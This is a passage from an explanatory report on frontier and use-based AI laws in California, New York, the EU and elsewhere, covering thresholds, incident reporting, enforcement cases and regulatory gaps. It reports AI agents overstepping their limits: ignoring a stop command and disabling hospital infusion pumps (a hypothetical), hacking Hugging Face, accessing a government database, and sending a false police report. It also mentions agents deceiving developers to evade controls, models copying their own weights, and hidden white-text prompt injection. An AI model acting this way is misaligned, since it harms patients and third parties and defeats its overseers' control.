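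| **Authority** | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One model from training to incident

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell it in California, New York and the EU early in 2027. It has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. It also files its statement in New York.

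Next, the developer assesses the risks, including the risk that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In our example, a model counts as dangerous under the developer's framework if at least 30% of amateurs who use it can answer a set of laboratory questions that normally require an expert. In a trial, 38% succeed, so the model crosses the threshold.

Under the framework, the developer then adds filters that block dangerous answers, watches accounts for suspicious requests and tightens the security of the weights. It repeats the trial with the filters on, and the share falls to 4%. For the EU, it also asks an independent evaluator to try to get past the filters and explains to the AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

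On release day, the developer publishes its transparency report, with a summary of both trials. The developer can leave out details that would expose trade secrets or endanger the public. Under SB 53, it must then describe what kind of details it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The European model report goes to the AI Office and contains much more detail.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the developer discovers that an agent running on the model ignored a command to stop and switched off several infusion pumps in a hospital, injuring a patient. New York requires a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. The AI Office requires a first report by 6 March if this was a serious cybersecurity breach, and by 16 March otherwise. California's ordinary deadline is also 16 March, but if the agent could still reach other patients' pumps, the developer must warn an authority by Tuesday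 morning.

### Who sets the standard?

The 30% threshold was the developer's own choice. A competitor could choose 60%, release the same model without extra filters, and still comply with California's SB 53. The law requires a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds and to follow that description, but it sets no minimum standard. Singhal's distinction between safety and security exposes this weakness. The Attorney General can check whether a developer kept within its own limits, but not whether those limits protect anyone.

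Publication may reduce the problem, since customers, journalists and rival firms can compare frameworks and ask why one threshold is twice another. The law also punishes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But a developer can legally lower its standards if it explains the change within 30 days.

Other duties don't depend on what the company promised. Every developer that SB 53 covers must report an incident within 15 days, publish the same list of facts about a new model, and refrain from retaliating against protected employees. These duties keep the public and the state informed, but they don't make a model safer by themselves.

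EU law comes closer to setting an outside standard for the model itself. Article 55 requires a provider to reduce systemic risks whether or not it promised to, and the Commission can evaluate a model and disagree with the provider's conclusion. But signatories to the Code still choose their own risk thresholds, so the strength of that standard depends largely on whether the AI Office has the staff and confidence to reject weak thresholds.

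### The first enforcement cases

The major developers already had safety frameworks when California made such frameworks compulsory. The legislature noted this in SB 53, but found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Outsiders can't easily judge how well they have complied since. The law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027.

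The first serious test came when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

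The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and withheld information from investigators. The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces.

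These allegations sound like breaches of SB 53, which requires developers to follow their frameworks and not to mislead people about catastrophic risk. But the caption of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws instead. One likely reason is that a court can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models under these older laws, whereas SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

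The harm may also have been too small, since a hack that injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage is hard to fit into SB 53's list of critical safety incidents. The state could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but it would then have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Unfair-competition law allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

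In November, four advocacy organisations used the same older law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups couldn't have sought penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can.

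Both lawsuits concern the systems that supporters of the narrow definition worry about, and loss of control is one of the dangers those supporters fear most. But the harm so far has been modest, and the plaintiffs have relied mainly on laws that predate modern AI. A law that sets its harm threshold at 50 casualties can require a company to prepare for a disaster, but it gives the state less legal basis to act when a frightening failure does little damage.

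Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict sales and impose fines. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these inquiries as the first test of the rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also has to establish that the Act covers these tests, which lawyers dispute because the Act exempts research.

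### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier bill before the US Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft whose definitions resembled California's. The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) and also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk.

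Unlike SB 53, it would let an official at the Department of Commerce set minimum requirements for those frameworks. In our example, the department might be able to tell the competitor that a 60% threshold was too high. The largest developers would also have to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by Commerce, to assess their governance and safeguards. Commerce could adjust the bill's definitions by rule as the technology changed, without waiting for Congress.

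In exchange, the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Its sponsors want to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill's audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The sponsors' June draft included a three-year ban on state laws, and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

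The bill also predates most of what the public now knows about escaped agents. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on keeping models contained. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

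### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

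Critics focused on those evaluators and on the difficulty of stopping a model. Under the draft, evaluators would register with Commerce but need no licence, and the developers they assess could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports a prediction by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The rule on fees wouldn't prevent this, because a developer unhappy with one evaluator could hire a more lenient one the following year.

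Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court must weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but is not told to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since the government's case would be about preventing deaths. The word "imminent" looks like a bigger obstacle, because a model that can teach amateurs to make a pathogen may be dangerous for years before anyone can identify a particular attack.

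The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. The FRONTIER Act does much the same, but Hashim points out that Anthropic's version would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would need a new Act of Congress.

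Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research. There is also a reasonable argument for involving a court, because an administration with unchecked power to block models could use it against companies it dislikes. Hashim thinks fear of such abuse explains much of the draft.

At first Anthropic defended the bill, with a spokesperson calling the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He promised to revise it and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

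The figures in Anthropic's draft mirror those in California's SB 53, which uses them to describe the disasters a company must plan for. California can enforce that duty long before any disaster is near. Anthropic's draft instead uses the figures as a threshold below which the federal government can't block a model.

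## What must companies do under laws that cover AI by its use?

Use-based laws can apply to a ten-person firm with simple software. In the EU, the maker of the hiring program in our example, which marks down women's applications, will have to assess the program's risks, keep records and declare that the program meets the rules before selling it. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027.

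### What the EU bans

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for high-risk ones, and requires disclosure for some others, such as public chatbots. Most remaining uses, such as filtering spam, carry almost no duties.

Article 5 lists the bans. A company may not infer its employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It also may not build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, each case depends on its circumstances. For example, the ban on live face recognition in public places has exceptions and concerns police use, so a shop that scans its customers' faces falls under other rules.

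The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, one on AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. A company that sells a general image generator breaks these bans if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the company has no reasonable safeguards. A business that uses the generator breaks them only if it is trying to make such material. Breaking an Article 5 ban risks the Act's highest fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, even though one fake image may harm only one person.

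### Which uses are high-risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, AI can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body has to assess before sale, such as a medical device or a lift. AI can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration.

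An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a single format would probably qualify. Our hiring program wouldn't, because it profiles applicants, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons, register the system and show the documentation to the authorities if they ask.

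A company's duties depend largely on the system's "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this covers uses the provider describes in its advertisements as well as in its instructions. A provider therefore can't avoid these duties by calling its program an "office assistant" in the manual while advertising it to recruiters as a way to rank candidates.

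If a recruitment agency turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the agency takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must then help with documents and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### The provider's duties, in order

Suppose a small firm in Lyon plans to launch the hiring program in 2028. It must start with risk management, which the European Commission's *Article 9* describes as a process that continues for as long as the system exists. The firm identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It removes or reduces these risks through design where it can, adds controls for those that remain, and gives customers the information and training they need.

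The firm must also test the program against thresholds it set beforehand. Say it decides that the program must shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for men. In the first test, the program shortlists 12% of women and 20% of men, a ratio of 60%, so the firm has to find the cause and fix it. The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, so the firm chooses its own threshold, much as large developers do under SB 53. But under Article 9 the threshold must suit the program's purpose, and a regulator could decide that 90% was too low.

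Under Article 10, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the firm must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. If the program learned from the decisions of managers who preferred men, adding more of those decisions won't remove the bias. Checking for ethnic bias may require data on applicants' ethnicity, and European data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus lets providers use it to find and correct bias if no other data will do, provided that they protect it and delete it afterwards.

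The firm must also write technical documentation before it sells the program, as Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* explains, and build the program to log its activity automatically. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for the documentation. The Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million.

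For human oversight, the recruiter must be able to understand the program's limits, overrule its ranking and stop it. A screen that showed her only a score and a "reject" button would hardly meet that requirement. The program must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. It shouldn't rank an applicant lower for using an unusual file format, or higher for hiding an instruction to the program in white text.

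The firm then carries out the conformity assessment, and it can assess a hiring program without an outside assessor. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems might need one. AI in a medical device goes through the assessment that the device already needs. After the assessment, the firm signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on many European products, and registers the program.

After the sale, the firm must monitor how the program performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the firm might have to report discrimination against women even if nobody was injured. The employer must also follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program and tell applicants that it is using AI.

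The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the rules on the most capable models. For smaller companies that break the high-risk rules, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### The delay

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules shortly before most of them were due to apply.

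| EU rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Most bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI for intimate images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclosure duties for chatbots and synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged; generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
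| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For some products the delay will last much longer. The high-risk rules won't apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. If the firm in Lyon launched its program in November 2027 instead, it could keep selling the same version to new customers for years without meeting the requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch early. Software makers that retrain their models often would benefit less, although they might argue that retraining isn't a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

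### Laws elsewhere

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, and required users to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The narrower replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and relies more on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and the chance to have a person review them.

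New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is narrower still. It covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex and ethnic group by the rate for the most successful group. In the Lyon firm's first test, the ratio for women would be 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6. The employer must publish that ratio, but the law sets no minimum and doesn't stop the employer from using the tool, though other discrimination laws might.

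California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets members of the public sue if a violation injures them, for at least $1,000 per violation.

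South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers both specific uses and very capable models. Providers of "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending must manage risks, explain results as far as possible and ensure human oversight. Developers of the most advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

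China regulates AI mainly through separate rules for particular services. Since 2022 it has issued rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. The rules cover discrimination and false information but also content that threatens state power, so covering more harms doesn't always give individuals more protection against the state. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

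### Do companies comply?

The best evidence, from New York City, is discouraging. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits (fewer than one for every 20 employers) and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law, since some may have used no automated tool and others may have decided that theirs didn't count. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially" helps only if its score is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor or overrides human judgment. An employer that uses the score as one of several equal factors can therefore skip the audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

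Lara Groves and colleagues found related problems when they interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, also published in 2024. Unclear definitions made it hard to decide what to audit, and auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software vendors. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they help explain the low number of audits.

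The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors also called the city's helpline about hiring tools and reported that three quarters of their calls were misdirected.

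Relying on complaints was always likely to fail here because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her. She is even less likely to complain if the employer illegally fails to notify her. Fines of at most $1,500 per violation also give a large employer little reason to publish an embarrassing ratio, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

There is less evidence on the other laws because most are new or haven't taken effect. About a year after the EU's first bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any enforcement action. Companies may have been obeying the bans, but many countries were also still deciding who would enforce them.

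### Can companies tell whether the law covers them?

To comply with the EU Act, a company first has to find out which rules apply to it. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, sorted 106 business uses of AI under the drafts of the Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and couldn't clearly classify the other 40%. The final Act is more specific, but the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines with practical examples. It published a draft in May, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

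Many companies turn to free online checkers, where they answer questions about an AI system and find out which rules apply. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and examined 12 that were public, fairly popular and based on the Act's final text. Eight of the 12 were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical evidence such as test results or documentation.

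They wrote six imaginary cases, including a program that screens CVs, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, and entered each into the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and listed duties, but only four established whether the user was the system's provider or its deployer (a company that uses someone else's system). A user could therefore receive the correct risk level with the wrong list of duties.

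Ten of the 12 checkers covered the banned and high-risk categories. Only four or five covered each of the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The six questionnaires that adapted their questions to earlier answers, including the Commission's own, covered none of these requirements. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a tool built only to classify risk may have done its job once it has identified the category. But a user whose system is high-risk still has to meet the requirements, and may not realise it.

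Some tools also classified systems wrongly. One treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns police use in public places. A chatbot wrongly called a high-risk system prohibited when the chatbot ran on an older model, but classified the system correctly when it ran on a newer one. In another test, a checker changed its answer after the user objected. None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent.

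Tao and colleagues also found that 65% of the sentences in an average report contained cautious words such as "may". Some caution is appropriate, since the answer may depend on facts the tool doesn't have. Their finding that the reports gave little practical advice depends on what counts as advice. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 (76%) were not instructions. If statements of legal duties also count as practical advice, the share of sentences without it falls to 15%.

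The researchers couldn't measure how often the checkers are wrong, because they didn't establish a definitive legal answer for every case. They also entered accurate facts, so a small business that misunderstands "biometric identification" would probably get worse results. They reasonably conclude that companies should use the checkers only for a first look. The checkers also go out of date easily. Even the paper, published in September 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of most remaining obligations and doesn't mention that the Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules.

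### Does breadth make compliance costly and slow?

Critics of broad laws argue that rules for so many uses cost too much and take too long to work out. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these come to about 5% to 9% of the system's price. Firms can spread much of this cost if they sell the same program to a thousand customers, but not if they build a system for a single hospital.

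The European Parliament and Council wrote in the Omnibus that the burden was heavier than expected because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up national authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the same delays. The Future of Privacy Forum found that in summer 2026 only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their contact point for the Act.

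Defenders of the Act can reply that this is a failure of preparation, which governments can fix without narrowing the law. The Omnibus partly supports this reply, since it left the main high-risk duties in place. It also offers cheaper ways to comply, such as simpler forms and fewer duplicate checks for products that other laws already cover.

But breadth probably contributed to the delay. Standards for high-risk AI have to work for exam marking, border control and medical devices, and every country needs officials who understand these uses. The EU's code for the most capable general-purpose models was only about ten weeks late. It concerned far fewer companies, and a single office in Brussels would supervise them.

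The history of Colorado's AI law suggests that political opposition matters as well. Colorado postponed and then replaced the law, although compliance there didn't depend on unfinished European standards. A broad law affects many industries, and each can lobby for a delay or an exemption.

### Are product-safety standards too technical?

Other critics think the EU's rules cover too little. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that such standards focus on technical measures and "will never be sufficient" for meaningful AI safety, because safety also depends on the people and organisations around the technology.

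Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety engineering and warns against confusing safety with reliability. A face-recognition program can identify people perfectly and still do great harm if an official uses it to persecute a minority. Flying is safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Testing only the software would miss the danger in the first case and exaggerate it in the second.

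He also worries that technology companies dominate the committees that write the standards, citing research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Those companies would benefit from standards that let them certify a general-purpose product once, however their customers use it.

The Act does contain some of what Dobbe wants. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse, the training of the people who will use the system, and evidence from real use. Public bodies and some private companies, such as lenders that score borrowers, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The bans also target social practices, such as reading employees' emotions, even when the system is accurate.

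Article 9 nevertheless supports part of his argument, because it limits the provider's risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Suppose the program from Lyon passes every fairness test, but an employer advertises its jobs only through a club with few female members. The company will still hire mostly men, even though the program ranks the applicants fairly. Testing the program will not reveal this problem, though the provider can warn about it.

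Dobbe is right that a technical standard can't guarantee safety in every workplace. Standards are still useful, because someone has to check whether the program itself marks women down, and a specific test is easier to enforce than a general duty to understand an organisation. New York's bias audit is meant to measure a social harm directly, but many employers seem able to avoid it. The EU will probably need both product standards and inspections of the organisations that use the products.

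### How broad are these laws?

None of these laws applies the broad definition in full. Legislators have chosen particular uses, such as hiring, lending and companion chatbots, and left most other AI systems under ordinary law. The European Commission expected in 2021 that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. A spam filter that loses a job offer harms the person it was meant for, but the EU Act sets no detailed safety duties for the filter's maker.

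These choices let regulators focus on decisions that affect people's lives. But coverage then depends on which harms legislators already recognise. The EU banned AI systems for making fake intimate images only after they had become widespread.

The EU duty closest to the broad definition concerns AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk. Originally, they had to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient literacy. Since the Omnibus, they have only had to take measures to support its development, and the Act explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

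## Which systems and harms does each kind of law miss?

Frontier laws and use-based laws have different gaps, and some harms are covered by neither. The table applies California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's rules on uses to four systems: the Lyon firm's hiring program, a companion chatbot popular with teenagers, a hospital assistant built on another company's model, and an agent that a large frontier developer uses for its own research but hasn't released. It treats the EU's postponed high-risk rules as already in force.

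| System | Duties under SB 53 | Duties under the EU's rules on uses | Harm that nobody clearly has to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring program** | None for its maker. If it runs on a frontier model, that model's developer considers only catastrophic risk | Maker: risk management, bias checks, records, conformity assessment. Employer: oversight and notice to applicants | The same person losing out at every employer that uses the program |
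| **Companion chatbot** | As above | Operator: tell users they are talking to an AI; obey the bans on manipulation and on exploiting children's age | Emotional dependence and self-harm, before launch |
| **Hospital assistant** | As above | Maker: full high-risk duties if it recommends treatment; usually almost none if it only drafts notes | Errors in notes that doctors later rely on |
| **Unreleased agent** | Developer: cover internal use in its framework; send California summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments | None, unless the developer uses it for a listed purpose such as hiring | A break-in at another company that injures nobody |

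European rules cover the hiring program more thoroughly than the other three, but they deal with one system and one employer at a time. Suppose 300 employers buy the program, and it consistently underrates people who have changed careers. The firm in Lyon must look for discrimination against women or ethnic groups, and each employer must supervise its own use. But no rule clearly requires anyone to check whether all 300 are rejecting the same few thousand people.

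### The companion chatbot

EU law regulates the companion chatbot much more lightly than the hiring program, although several families have sued over the deaths of teenagers who used such chatbots. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants but not providing companionship, so the chatbot's operator needn't carry out a documented risk assessment before launch.

The EU AI Act requires that users be told they are dealing with an AI, a rule that aims to reduce deception and manipulation, according to *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* (Soares, 2026). Article 5 also bans manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of a person's age, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A careful operator would test for such harm, but the ban doesn't require operators to keep evidence of the tests.

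Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played fictional characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the company had designed the service so that children became dependent on it, and had done too little when her son wrote about suicide. Other families filed similar suits, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with several families, so no court decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

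SB 53 would not have covered these deaths even if it had been in force. There were too few of them, and the casualties must come from a single incident, so even a hundred teenagers who died separately, each after months of private conversation, would not qualify as a catastrophe. The deaths also did not involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Supporters of the narrow definition can reply that SB 53 wasn't meant to protect children from chatbots and that a separate law should. California has one, SB 243, so the reply is fair there. It is weaker in Europe, where the AI Act doesn't require the operator to assess the risk of self-harm before launch.

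Families can still sue after harm occurs. From 9 December 2026, EU product liability rules cover software and medically recognised psychological harm. But a successful claim is worth only what the company can pay. Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

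### The hospital assistant and the unreleased agent

Two versions of the same hospital software can be subject to very different legal requirements. Software that recommends drug doses is normally a medical device that an outside body has to assess, so it counts as high-risk. Software that only turns a doctor's dictation into notes usually isn't a medical device, but if it writes "50 mg" when the doctor said "15 mg", a nurse may still give the patient the wrong dose.

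The unreleased agent is the only one of the four for which SB 53 requires more than the EU's rules on uses do. Even so, developers can easily satisfy SB 53's duty to send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing the risk less thoroughly.

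Such an agent may also fall below SB 53's compute threshold. It is unclear from public information whether the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face exceeded it. LawAI therefore wants California to make frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. An executive order has already directed state agencies to recommend a new definition of a reportable incident that would cover such break-ins.

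### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models could fill some of these gaps. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But legislators had written the definition of a serious incident for finished systems, and they didn't adapt it when they added the rules on models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

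- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition fits the hospital assistant much better than the Hugging Face break-in. As LawAI explains, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the definition includes one patient's death as a serious incident but not an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

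If the companion chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider may have to report a teenager's suicide, because the model may have led to it indirectly. The chatbot's operator doesn't have to report it, because the Act's reporting duty for finished systems covers only high-risk ones. If the chatbot runs on a smaller model, the Act doesn't require anyone to report the death.

The Commission works around this by interpreting the definition broadly. Under its guidelines on general-purpose models, the definition covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights, possibly by the model itself. LawAI infers that a breach can be something a model does as well as something done to it. The EU's Code of Practice supports this reading, since it calls for signatories to report a serious breach if their model's involvement led to it. Signatories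 must also track relevant information throughout the model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

This is a sensible reading of the duty's purpose, and it comes from the only body that enforces the rules on models. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts, and a company could argue that the Commission has added a category the legislators left out. The workaround also helps mainly with cyberattacks. If a model gives someone a workable recipe for a nerve agent, it is unclear whether its provider must report anything before anyone is hurt. LawAI would like the AI Office to confirm that the duty covers such events, as well as near misses that reveal a greater systemic risk.

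Other official documents haven't settled the question. The Commission's 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents left out the reporting duty for models, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The Commission published a reporting template for models that November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, but it is of little help to companies that don't know whether they have to report.

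OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report an earlier incident involving a public software registry, and it hasn't said whether it reported one involving an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty is part of the reason. It discusses a safe harbour like aviation's, which protects people from sanctions when they report an incident. A company would then have less reason to choose the narrowest reading of the law.

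### Testing and use before release

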